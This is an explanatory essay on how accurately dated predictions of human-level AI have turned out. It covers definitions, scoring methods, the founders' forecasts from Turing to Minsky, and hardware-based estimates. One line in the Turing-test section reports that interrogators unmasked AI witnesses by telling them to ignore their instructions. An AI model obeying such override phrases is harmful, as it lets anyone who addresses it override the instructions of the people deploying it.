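# How accurate dated predictions of human-level AI have been, and why

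## How a dated prediction can be scored before the event

Human-level AI means artificial intelligence that matches people across the range of intellectual work. Companies and forecasting sites usually call it artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no agreed definition. Scientists, inventors, company founders and professional forecasters have predicted dates for its arrival since about 1950, at first in talks and papers, and later through surveys of AI researchers, forecasting websites and models of computer hardware. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American policy research organisation RAND, found that expert forecasts had shifted within five years from around mid-century towards the near term. Prediction markets and models based on computing power now centre on the 2030s.

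These predictions are hard to score because the oldest dates have passed but most of the recent ones have not, and during 2026 several prominent people began saying that human-level AI had already arrived. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, because too few predictions have a known outcome for anyone to check who is good at making them. A fair amount can still be assessed with simple arithmetic and a decision about what counts as the arrival of human-level AI.

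### What counts as arrival

The oldest target, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, is for a machine to pass for a person in a typed conversation. Machines have now met it. In March 2025, researchers at the University of California San Diego found that people judged the language model GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, much more often than they judged the actual humans to be human, according to an article by Erika Johnson for the university.

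OpenAI's charter reserves the term AGI for highly autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that economic value depends on wages, regulation, institutions and what a society chooses to reward. The threshold in this definition could therefore move even if AI systems did not change.

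The research group AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers, uses two stricter targets. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when machines, without human help, can do every task better than people and at lower cost. Full automation of labour exists when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both definitions exclude work where being human matters in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and both concern what is feasible rather than what employers have adopted.

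Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the researchers' combined forecast in the October 2023 survey gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and full automation a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years later. The gap is surprising because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so a machine that beats people at every task ought to beat them at every job. No individual contradicted themselves, since according to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, some participants were asked about HLMI and others about full automation. But both groups came from the same pool of published researchers, and the 2016 and 2022 surveys also produced gaps of more than sixty years.

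Grace and colleagues do not know the cause. They point out that the people asked about full automation had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had then tried to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. It seems plausible that thinking about such an occupation led them to give later dates. If so, a good part of the 69 years comes from the way the questions were asked.

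Even careful readers confuse one prediction target with another. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although survey respondents were told to think of "feasibility, not adoption". Scoring the 2116 date against employment figures would therefore test a prediction about adoption, which respondents did not make.

### Where things stood in December 2026

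AI systems are furthest ahead of people in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. The company says an internal model generated the proof and a second model formalised and checked it. In November AI systems helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes the community around Lean, a proof-checking program, as announcing its "full confidence" in the proof. Human researchers still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies for November's results, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026).

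Results elsewhere are more uneven. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) collects the scores of GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI released in September. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments that come without instructions, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. It did less well on tests of computer use and professional work, scoring 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Without human scores for comparison, we can't conclude from these last three results that Astra is worse than people, but they are far from "every task". There is also little sign in the wider economy that machines are doing most paid work. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) sees no large effect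 on GDP or employment so far.

Some people say AGI is already here. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported from the launch briefing that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believes the company has reached it. When a journalist asked whether this was a formal declaration, the reply was that AGI was a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived with Astra. Neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition or a test, and both have a commercial interest in the claim. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

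A much better case appeared in *Nature* early in the year, well before Astra. Four academics at UC San Diego (the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, with Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks) argued that existing language models already had general intelligence. They started with the standard of a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, then removed requirements that no individual person meets, such as perfection and mastery of every field. They argued that making things up doesn't disqualify models, since people have false memories. Nor does lacking a body, since Stephen Hawking worked almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and nobody thought him less intelligent for it.

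As Johnson summarises the argument, the four sorted the evidence into three tiers of rising difficulty. The lowest tier is ordinary literacy and conversation. The second is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few humans achieve. They judged that leading models had met the first two tiers, and that this was enough. The proofs of autumn 2026 are at least some evidence that models are starting to meet the highest tier too.

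Nearly all the dated predictions worth scoring are about which tasks machines will perform. One reader argued in a reply on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026) that performance cannot be a criterion of intelligence, because a large enough look-up table could in principle handle any task. That may be a good objection to calling the models intelligent, but it doesn't apply to these predictions.

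Other researchers deny that the models are general enough. Musser interviewed several for *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. Joscha Bach says a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text and use far less computing power. Ben Goertzel, who was promoting AGI long before companies took up the term, says Astra only does faster what he could do himself. Musser also cites Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who disagrees. He thinks AGI came with the first large language models and said so in print in 2023. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales is confident that an eight-year-old can do some trivial things that Astra cannot. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a benchmark on which Astra did very well, says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, puts AGI two to three years away, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'It's Soon'*.

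Much of this disagreement is about which standard to use. Chen and his co-authors compare a model with one person, whereas HLMI compares machines with every kind of worker at every task, including manual ones like wiring a house, and also requires the machines to be cheaper. Chen and his co-authors could therefore be entirely right even if HLMI is still decades away.

The choice of definition can drastically change a forecast's score. A 2010 prediction that human-level AI would arrive in 2025 was excellent by Chen's standard but has already failed by the HLMI standard. A prediction of 2060 was a generation too late by Chen's standard but has not yet been proved wrong by the HLMI standard. The fair rule is to score forecasters against the target they wrote down at the time. HLMI and full automation have clearly not arrived. "Most economically valuable work" has probably not arrived either,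 though that wording leaves more room for argument. If a forecaster wrote down no target, a precise score is impossible, and it is better to give a range than to pick the most convenient definition.

### The forms a prediction takes

A single year, such as "2045", is the most common form of prediction and close to the least useful, because it doesn't show how surprised the forecaster would be if human-level AI arrived in 2040 or 2060. "Within twenty years" is a little better because it sets a deadline, so the prediction can fail. But a forecaster who was certain and one who thought it slightly more likely than not might both use those words, and their predictions should be scored very differently after the twenty years.

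A median date is the year by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance that the event has happened. If the event hasn't happened by then, that is only weak evidence against the forecast, because the forecaster also gave that outcome a 50% chance.

People often confuse the median with the modal year, the single year a forecaster thinks most likely. Suppose someone gives 2028 a 15% chance and each year from 2029 to 2045 a 5% chance. The modal year is 2028, but the median is 2035, when the running total reaches 50%. The headline "Expert predicts 2028" would be accurate but misleading, because the forecaster sees an 85% chance that 2028 will end without the event. Todd points out that AI 2027, a widely read scenario of rapid progress, gave a modal forecast, not a median.

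The most informative form of prediction is a full distribution, which gives a probability of arrival by each year, but few people volunteer one. Grace and colleagues built theirs by asking each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitting a smooth curve through each person's three points, and averaging the curves. They counted an answer of "never" as 100 million years. The 2023 curve for HLMI reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, while the curve for full automation doesn't reach 10% until 2037. A scorer can use such a curve to work out, in any year, how surprised the forecaster should be that the event has or hasn't happened.

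### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration alone is not enough, because someone who knows only how often such events happen on average can achieve it by giving that figure every time. The Brier score also rewards telling likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect.

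Suppose four people forecast the same twenty events, of which fourteen happen.

| Forecaster | Probabilities given | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 70% to every event | 0.21 |
| Ben | 90% to ten events, of which nine happen; 50% to the other ten, of which five happen | 0.17 |
| Carla | 95% to every event | 0.27 |
| Dev | 50% to every event | 0.25 |

Anna's score is the average of the squares of fourteen errors of 0.3 and six errors of 0.7. She and Ben are both perfectly calibrated, but Ben scores better because he knew something about which events were more likely. Carla leaned the right way on most questions but still scored worse than Dev, who in effect refused to answer, because squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

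All this requires many questions with known answers, but the arrival of human-level AI is a single event. A forecaster who gave it a 10% chance of happening by now gets a Brier score of 0.01 because it has not happened, though a score on one question is no evidence of calibration.

### Why a list of failed predictions misleads

Until human-level AI exists, a dated prediction of it can fail only by being too early. Popular collections of failed AI predictions therefore don't prove that the field is too optimistic, even though almost all of them list predictions whose dates were too early.

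If ten experts in 2000 had predicted human-level AI for 2010, 2020, 2030 and so on up to 2100, two of the ten predictions would have failed by the end of 2026, both by being too early. If the event then came in 2055, five experts would have been too early and five too late, so the group's predictions would have been centred on the right date. If it came in 2150, all ten would have been too early, most of them badly. The same two predictions would have failed by 2026 in either case, so those failures cannot show whether the group was well centred or far too early.

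Statisticians call a record like this censored because predictions with early dates can already have failed, while nobody can yet judge those with later dates. Counting the open predictions along with the failed ones corrects for this. If nine of the ten experts had named years before 2026, the group would have been too optimistic whatever happened next. Two failures out of ten are unremarkable. A complete set of the predictions made at a given time is therefore much better evidence than a collection of the embarrassing ones.

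### What non-arrival is worth as evidence

Censored predictions, those whose event has not happened yet, can still be partly scored if the forecaster gave probabilities. A forecaster who gave probability F to human-level AI arriving by now gave probability 1 − F to it not having arrived, which is what happened. Statisticians call 1 − F the likelihood, and a forecaster with a higher likelihood has done better so far.

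Suppose one forecaster has F = 0.5 and a more cautious one has F = 0.1. Non-arrival has a likelihood of 0.5 under the first forecast and 0.9 under the second, so it favours the cautious forecaster by 1.8 to 1. Somebody who began with equal trust in the two should now put about 64% on the cautious one having the better model and 36% on the bolder one. This is a small shift after years of waiting, given that their values of F differed by a factor of five.

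A scorer also cannot strengthen the case by counting each year without human-level AI as a separate success, because 1 − F already includes all of those years. Another problem is that anyone who thought human-level AI impossible has F = 0 and therefore gets a likelihood of 1, the highest possible, however bad their reasons.

If the event has arrived, the likelihoods become 0.5 and 0.1, which favours the bolder forecaster by 5 to 1. This is stronger evidence than non-arrival provides for the cautious forecaster. The score can therefore depend heavily on how the event is defined. The 2023 survey's curve gives HLMI roughly a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, much like the cautious forecaster's prediction. As long as HLMI has not arrived, the survey's score barely suffers. But a scorer who took Brockman's word that AGI had arrived, and treated his AGI as the survey's HLMI, would have to conclude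 that something the survey rated very unlikely had happened.

### Why milestones say more

A milestone is a narrower achievement that people can check before the main date, such as a benchmark score or the solution of a famous problem. Milestones help because there are many of them and some do happen by then. Suppose the same two forecasters also gave probabilities for ten milestones, 50% each from the bolder one and 10% each from the cautious one, and six of the ten happened. The likelihood of that exact pattern is 0.5^10 for the bolder forecaster, or about one in a thousand, and 0.1^6 × 0.9^4 for the cautious one, or less than one in a million. The milestones therefore favor the bolder forecaster by nearly 1,500 to 1, while the non-arrival of human-level AI favored the cautious one by only 1.8 to 1.

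That figure wrongly assumes the milestones are independent. One unexpected advance in training methods can enable models to pass several benchmarks at once, so ten milestones might amount to only three or four independent tests. Even three independent predictions that all came true would favour the bolder forecaster by 125 to 1.

Some forecasts of real milestones have already been far off. In August 2025 Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most people on the same forecasting panel expected. The score reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the scale of the Millennium problems was about 2054. AI solved one less than two years after the survey. Todd had given that event a 7% chance by the end of 2027, a forecast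 with a Brier score of 0.86, which is worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have received.

Milestones also have a weakness, because someone has to argue that they are linked to the main event. The researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to write a bestselling novel some twenty years before it could solve a long-standing mathematical problem, so they were wrong about both the order in which abilities would come and the speed. A forecaster can also predict progress in mathematics far too late and be about right on the economy, as Todd was. He expected most of the economy to carry on as normal for a while, and it has.

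## Predictions by the founders of the field, 1950 to 1970

All but one of the founders' deadlines passed long ago, so most of their predictions can now be scored. Several were narrower than the versions people repeat today, so the original wording matters.

### Turing's fifty years

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator holds typed conversations with a person and a computer, and has to decide which is the person. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about 10^9 binary digits (125 megabytes) would play so well that, after five minutes of questioning, the average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of telling correctly which player was the person. He also expected that by the end of the century one could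 speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

The 70% figure is often mistaken for the pass mark of the Turing test. If interrogators couldn't tell a machine from a person, they would be guessing, and would be right only 50% of the time. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber pointed out in *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014) that Turing was therefore predicting something much easier than passing the test. Even *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), a careful study of such forecasts, gives Turing's prediction in one place as "An AI will pass the Turing test by 2000", though it gives the 30% figure correctly in another.

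Turing also gave a date for a harder version of the test, with no questions barred. In a BBC discussion in 1952, the mathematician Max Newman suggested that it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance at this. Turing agreed and said at least a hundred years. *Testing Turing's five minutes, parallel-paired imitation game*, a report on a 2008 contest, mentions this later estimate, which most accounts of his forecasting leave out.

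Turing admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his views, and he offered only a rough calculation. Estimates of the brain's storage ran from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits, and he thought that higher thinking used only a small fraction of it. He considered existing machines fast enough, so the problem was "mainly one of programming". Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people working for fifty years would produce about 1.1 billion digits, enough to fill the machine's storage. He chose the fifty years as an input to this calculation. He thought this method was too slow and suggested building a simple "child" program and teaching it. According to Jack Copeland's introduction to the paper, Turing's friend Robin Gandy said it was meant partly as "propaganda", which may help explain why Turing published a date on such thin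 evidence.

Programs were still far from fulfilling Turing's prediction when its deadline came. In 2000 Dartmouth College hosted the Loebner contest, an annual competition for chatbots, with six programs and four people as contestants. Judges correctly distinguished programs from people 91% of the time after five minutes and 93% after fifteen, according to The Dartmouth's *College hosts computer IQ contest* (2000). The organiser, the philosopher James Moor, concluded in *The status and future of the Turing test* (2001) that the results had disconfirmed the prediction.

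In June 2014 the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that played a 13-year-old boy, had passed the Turing test. It had fooled a third of the 30 judges, up from 25% in 2008 and 29% in 2012, according to *Eugene Goostman has done it again!*. That satisfies Turing's 70% wording, but it is weak evidence even for the easy version of his prediction. The chatbot would have failed if it had fooled two fewer judges. Shieber reports one judge's estimate that each conversation had only four or five exchanges, because judges held two at once and the replies were slow. The character of a child with poor English also excused almost any bad answer.

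*Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) provided much stronger evidence. With the best of the prompts tested, people took the language model GPT-4 for a human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for real humans. *Who are you?* (2026) describes a much larger online game with two-minute chats, in which more than 1.5 million players were right in only 60% of their games against bots. In both cases the interrogator talked to one partner at a time, which is easier for the machine than Turing's design, where a real person is there for comparison.

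Jones and Bergen then ran the three-party game, which produced the 73% result for GPT-4.5 mentioned earlier (*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, 2026). In their study, 126 undergraduates and 158 online participants took turns as interrogator and human witness. The interrogator had five minutes to question a person and an AI system on a split screen. The analysis covers 1,023 games.

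GPT-4.5 did so well only when prompted to act as an introverted young person who used slang. With the same prompt, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B won 56% of its games. Without that persona, GPT-4.5 won 36% and LLaMa 38%. Those rates fail the test but still meet Turing's prediction, because interrogators were right less than 70% of the time. When the researchers later gave a new group a full fifteen minutes, GPT-5 won 59% of the games and LLaMa 56%.

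For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turns the user's statements back into questions. Shieber had suggested that ELIZA arguably fulfilled Turing's prediction some 35 years early. It came surprisingly close to Turing's threshold: interrogators were right 77% of the time overall, and 73% among the online participants. Since such a simple program can nearly reach the threshold, reaching it doesn't require much intelligence.

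Interrogators rarely asked the kind of questions Turing imagined, about sonnets, sums and chess problems. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, while 61% included small talk. The most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its instructions.

Results from other recent tests are mixed. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that Finnish judges were right in 17 of 36 games, although the researchers had expected the language to reveal the machine. But in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people could pick out AI agents in group discussions, where the agents' messages were more than three times as long as human ones. Those models had not been specially tuned for the task.

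Turing's main prediction therefore came true around 2023, about 23 years later than his fifty-year forecast. His hundred-year estimate looks at least 27 years too long, if fifteen minutes with ordinary interrogators counts as "no questions barred". Experts might still be able to identify the machines after hours of questioning.

Turing's prediction also specified a storage capacity of about 10^9 binary digits. An ordinary desktop computer in 2000 had far more disk space than that, but nobody had written the program. LLaMa-3.1-405B, stored in the usual way, takes up about 6,500 times Turing's figure. Eugene Goostman was probably small enough to fit, so the weakest of the successful results best matches the prediction's full wording. People now routinely speak of machines thinking, as Turing predicted, but they can still expect philosophers to object.

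### The Dartmouth proposal

In August 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. Their proposal, which introduced the term "artificial intelligence", rested on the conjecture that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. They listed several problems, including using language, forming concepts and self-improvement, and thought that ten well-chosen people could make "a significant advance" on one or more of them in two months. People sometimes wrongly cite the proposal as a promise to build a machine with every feature of intelligence in one summer.

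Participants came and went during the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, and no joint breakthrough followed. The most impressive program shown there was the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in formal logic, but Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw had largely worked it out before the summer. The prediction probably failed, though "significant" is too vague to be sure. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes Dartmouth among its five cases and concludes from them that experts are generally overconfident.

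### Four predictions for 1967

Simon and Newell were much more specific. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) is the printed version of a speech Simon gave on 14 November 1957 at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reproduces long extracts. Simon admitted that successful programs of the kind he had in mind were "still very few". His examples were the Logic Theorist, a computer in Illinois that composed counterpoint, and programs that could tell the letter O from the letter A, play decent draughts or design small electric motors. On this basis he made four predictions for the next ten years.

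**A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it.** This prediction came true thirty years late. One chess player, quoted in Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon*, had read about the program behind the prediction and laughed, "because I knew too much about chess". In 1967 the best program, MIT's Mac Hack, played in human tournaments at about the level of a club amateur. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997. The title was not at stake, but Simon had allowed for that with the clause about the rules.

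**A computer would discover and prove an important new theorem.** When this came true depends on what counts as "discover" and "important". In 1976 a computer checked the many cases in the proof of the four-colour theorem, but humans had devised the proof. In 1996 a program by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory found a proof of the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. This is the earliest fair candidate, and it came 29 years late. Few people outside the subject would have called it important, but many would say so of the Navier–Stokes proof that OpenAI's model generated in 2026, 59 years late. Humans had posed both problems, so neither proof fulfils the prediction if "discover" requires the machine to think of the statement as well.

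**A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.** This prediction can't be given a date of fulfilment, because Simon didn't say which critics or how many. By the 1990s a program by the composer David Cope was writing pieces in the style of Bach, and one audience mistook its work for real Bach. But Simon's prediction was about critics, and the critics disagreed. Simon already had one favourable opinion in 1957, from a "competent judge" who found the Illinois computer's music interesting.

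**Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of programs.** Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) explain that a program that solves problems as a person does is also a theory of that person, because it predicts which problems the person will solve and how long each will take. Psychologists adopted the language of information processing, and many now build computational models. But most theories in psychology are still verbal or statistical, so this prediction, the one closest to the speakers' own expertise, has failed outright.

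Simon ended with the bigger claim that there were already "machines that think, that learn and that create", and that in "a visible future" they would handle every problem to which people had applied their minds. The mathematician Richard Bellman called it irresponsible to use such words without defining them. In a reply quoted by Gigerenzer and Goldstein, Simon and Newell said the words meant "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans". This rules out the charitable reading that they were speaking loosely.

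### Predictions of human-level AI itself

Simon's *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) gave a number of years instead of the "visible future". It said that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". This prediction was about what would be technically possible, like the modern surveys' question about full automation of labour, and Simon expected people to keep many jobs for economic reasons. By 1985 the leading commercial AI products were expert systems, which applied hand-written rules to a narrow subject such as choosing the parts for a computer order. No machine could do every kind of work a person could, and none can in December 2026.

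In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, judged it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He defined such a machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, it could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

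Good's prediction did not come true, but he deserves credit for being the only one of the founders discussed here to attach anything like a probability to human-level AI. If "more probable than not" meant 55%, his Brier score is 0.30, only slightly worse than the 0.25 for a coin toss. Simon, who expressed no doubt, would score close to 1.

Minsky wrote in *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines* (1967) that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". A generation is 25 or 30 years, so the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997. By then machines could play superb chess but could not hold a conversation, describe a photograph or follow a children's story. His description fits 2026 much better, about thirty years after the deadline.

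In November 1970, *Life* magazine attributed a more extreme prediction to Minsky. The journalist Brad Darrach quoted him as saying that "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" would exist in three to eight years, or by 1978 at the latest. It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and within months it would reach genius level. Minsky later said that Darrach had misquoted him. His own book, published three years earlier, gives the denial some support because in it he predicted something similar within a generation.

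The quotation should therefore not count as firm evidence of what Minsky predicted, though his record is poor even without it. Darrach also wrote that other researchers thought the timetable too short and that many estimated fifteen years. If he reported their views accurately, they were wrong too. But researchers as a whole may have expected a longer wait than those whom journalists quoted, since Donald Michie's survey two years later found many who expected fifty years or more.

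### The RAND panel of 1964

Most of these predictions come from one or two people with a programme to promote. The exception is a study that Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer ran at RAND, *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questionnaires separately, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then revise their own over several rounds. Those with unusual answers have to give reasons. The method is meant to pool what people know while stopping the most senior or talkative person from dominating. About eighty experts took part, divided among six subjects, including automation.

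The panels gave dates for some milestones but not for human-level AI. They expected automatic translation in the 1970s and household robots in wide use by the late 1980s. Their median date was about 1990 for a machine that could understand a standard IQ test printed in English and score above 150.

Translation good enough for everyday use came in the 2010s. Language models began to approach the IQ target in the mid-2020s, about 35 years after the date the panel predicted. General household robots are still not widely used.

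The panel was still too optimistic, despite its structured method and broader membership. Its error was proportionally somewhat smaller than Simon and Newell's. The panel predicted 26 years for the IQ test, which took about 60, while Simon and Newell predicted ten for a chess champion, which took 40. One comparison between different tasks is not enough to show that the Delphi method helped.

| Prediction | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 |
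|---|---|---|
| Turing: interrogators right no more than 70% of the time | About 2000 | About 2023 |
| Turing: a chance with no questions barred | 2052 or later | 2025, in short conversations |
| Simon and Newell: chess champion | 1967 | 1997 |
| Simon and Newell: important new theorem | 1967 | Between 1996 and 2026 |
| Simon and Newell: music that critics value | 1967 | No agreed date |
| Simon and Newell: psychological theories as programs | 1967 | Has not happened |
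| RAND panel: IQ score above 150 | About 1990 | Mid-2020s |
| Simon: any work a person can do | 1985 | Has not happened |
| Minsky: few compartments of intellect left | 1992 to 1997 | Arguable in 2026 |
| Good: ultraintelligent machine | 2000 | Has not happened |

### Why the first successes misled them

The early programs worked by search. To prove a theorem, a program tries the steps that the rules allow, then the steps that could follow each of those, until it finds a proof. If there are ten options at every step, a five-step proof means checking at most 100,000 sequences, which takes a tenth of a second on a computer that checks a million a second. A twenty-step proof means 10^20 sequences, which would take the same computer about three million years. A computer a thousand times faster could search only three steps further in the same time.

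Researchers knew this, so they used heuristics, rules of thumb for ignoring unpromising options. These did very well on small problems. The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on logic. The founders expected that better heuristics and faster computers would make the method work on large problems. But a heuristic that cuts the options at each step from ten to three still leaves about 3.5 billion sequences of twenty steps, and the rules that worked in logic were of little use elsewhere.

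After the early successes, Newell turned more and more to the "limitations and inflexibilities" that kept his programs from becoming a general theory of the mind, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (1997).

The other difficulty, besides search, was everyday knowledge. Chess and logic have a short list of rules and a clear goal, but most real-life problems don't. In 1960 the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel gave the example "The box was in the pen". A translator has to realise that this pen is an enclosure for a child, because a box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. That fact isn't part of grammar, and people know millions of others like it.

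Researchers underestimated the difficulty of vision just as badly. In 1966 MIT assigned a group of students to build a large part of a visual system over the summer, but computers did not rival people at naming the objects in photographs until about 2015. Turing had partly avoided this problem because his game does not require vision, and he offered his storage estimate for play "against a blind man".

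The founders' underlying mistake was to judge how hard a task would be for a machine by how hard it is for people. Chess and proofs are hard for people, and people who are good at them are usually capable of much else, so a machine that could do them seemed to be most of the way to general intelligence. Seeing and everyday understanding feel effortless, so they seemed like details that could be left for later. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticized this kind of extrapolation as early as 1965. Robert French wrote in *The Turing Test* (2000) that by the end of the century the mood had turned from "unbridled optimism" to an awareness of "immense difficulties".

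### Were only the dates wrong?

The founders arguably predicted the right milestones but dated them too early. Machines did eventually beat the world chess champion, prove important theorems and pass for people in conversation, and many educated people in 1957 would have said that none of this could ever happen. Somebody who believed the founders about what was possible but ignored their dates would have made better predictions than somebody who believed those skeptics.

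Setting the dates aside is a weak defence of the forecasts. A prediction with no deadline can't fail as long as the thing is possible, so there is little left to score. A standard correction wouldn't fix the dates either, because nobody in 1965 could have known which multiplier to apply. Turing's main prediction took about one and a half times as long as he allowed, and the chess prediction took four times as long. Simon allowed twenty years for machines to do all human work, and after more than sixty they still can't.

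A computer did become chess champion, as Simon and Newell predicted, but this was a poor milestone for human-level AI. They expected the champion to come out of research on how people think, as one sign of a general ability to solve problems. Deep Blue instead won by examining about 200 million positions a second, which no human player does, and it could do nothing but play chess.

Something similar happened to Turing's game. Benjamin Bergen, who helped run the 2025 test, says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the game increasingly measures "humanlikeness" rather than intelligence, because the models won partly by making human mistakes.

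Turing's prediction held up best, partly because of his method. He allowed fifty years, compared with Simon and Newell's ten, stated a threshold that others could test, and called his beliefs conjectures. He also doubted that anyone could write the program by hand, and suggested teaching a machine instead. The language models that eventually fulfilled his prediction learned from text, although they needed far more text than any child does.

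## Dates drawn from computer hardware: Moravec, Vinge, Kurzweil and Legg

Turing thought the computers of 1950 were already fast enough and, apart from more storage, mainly needed the right program. John McCarthy, one of the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop, still believed something similar in the 1970s. His student Hans Moravec, who was trying to make a computer see, found the laboratory's machine far too slow even for that. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls McCarthy joking that AI needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Moravec thought it needed much faster computers, and that he could estimate roughly when they would arrive.

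To predict human-level AI from hardware trends, a forecaster estimates how many operations the brain performs each second, plots how much computing power a fixed sum of money has bought over the years, and extends the line until it reaches the brain's figure. This gives the date when that sum should buy hardware as powerful as the brain. Predicting human-level AI also requires an assumption about how soon the software will follow, which people who quote these forecasts often leave out.

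### From the retina to the brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started with the retina because biologists understand it well and robot vision programs do a similar job. He estimated that the retina performs about a million detections of edges and movement ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, which gives 10^14 (100 trillion) instructions per second for the whole brain.

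According to Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, a personal computer in 1997 managed a little over 10^8 instructions per second. That was about a million times too few, and a millionfold increase is twenty doublings. Computing power had doubled every two years up to the 1970s, every eighteen months in the 1980s and every year by the late 1990s. The date therefore depends on which of these rates continues:

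| Doubling time | Cheap machine reaches 10^14 | Delay if the brain needs ten times more |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2017 | 3.3 years |
| 18 months | 2027 | 5 years |
| 24 months | 2037 | 6.6 years |

Moravec predicted that a $1,000 machine would match the brain's computing power in the 2020s. A tenfold error in his estimate of that power moves the date only a little, because a tenfold increase takes only about 3.3 doublings. He raised his estimate from 10^13 calculations per second in *Mind Children* (1988) to 10^14 ten years later, yet the date for the $1,000 machine stayed near 2030, partly because prices had fallen faster than he expected.

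The method needs this tolerance because the estimates are very rough. By Moravec's figures, the brain has about a thousand times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times its volume. Scaling by neurons instead of volume would have made his 1998 estimate a hundred times smaller.

Some errors in estimating the brain's computing power would be large enough to matter. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, describes a 1992 workshop where most participants thought hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, in which case the computers of the day might be ten orders of magnitude short. Closing that gap would take 33 doublings, or about fifty years at eighteen months each, and few people would trust a price trend to last that long.

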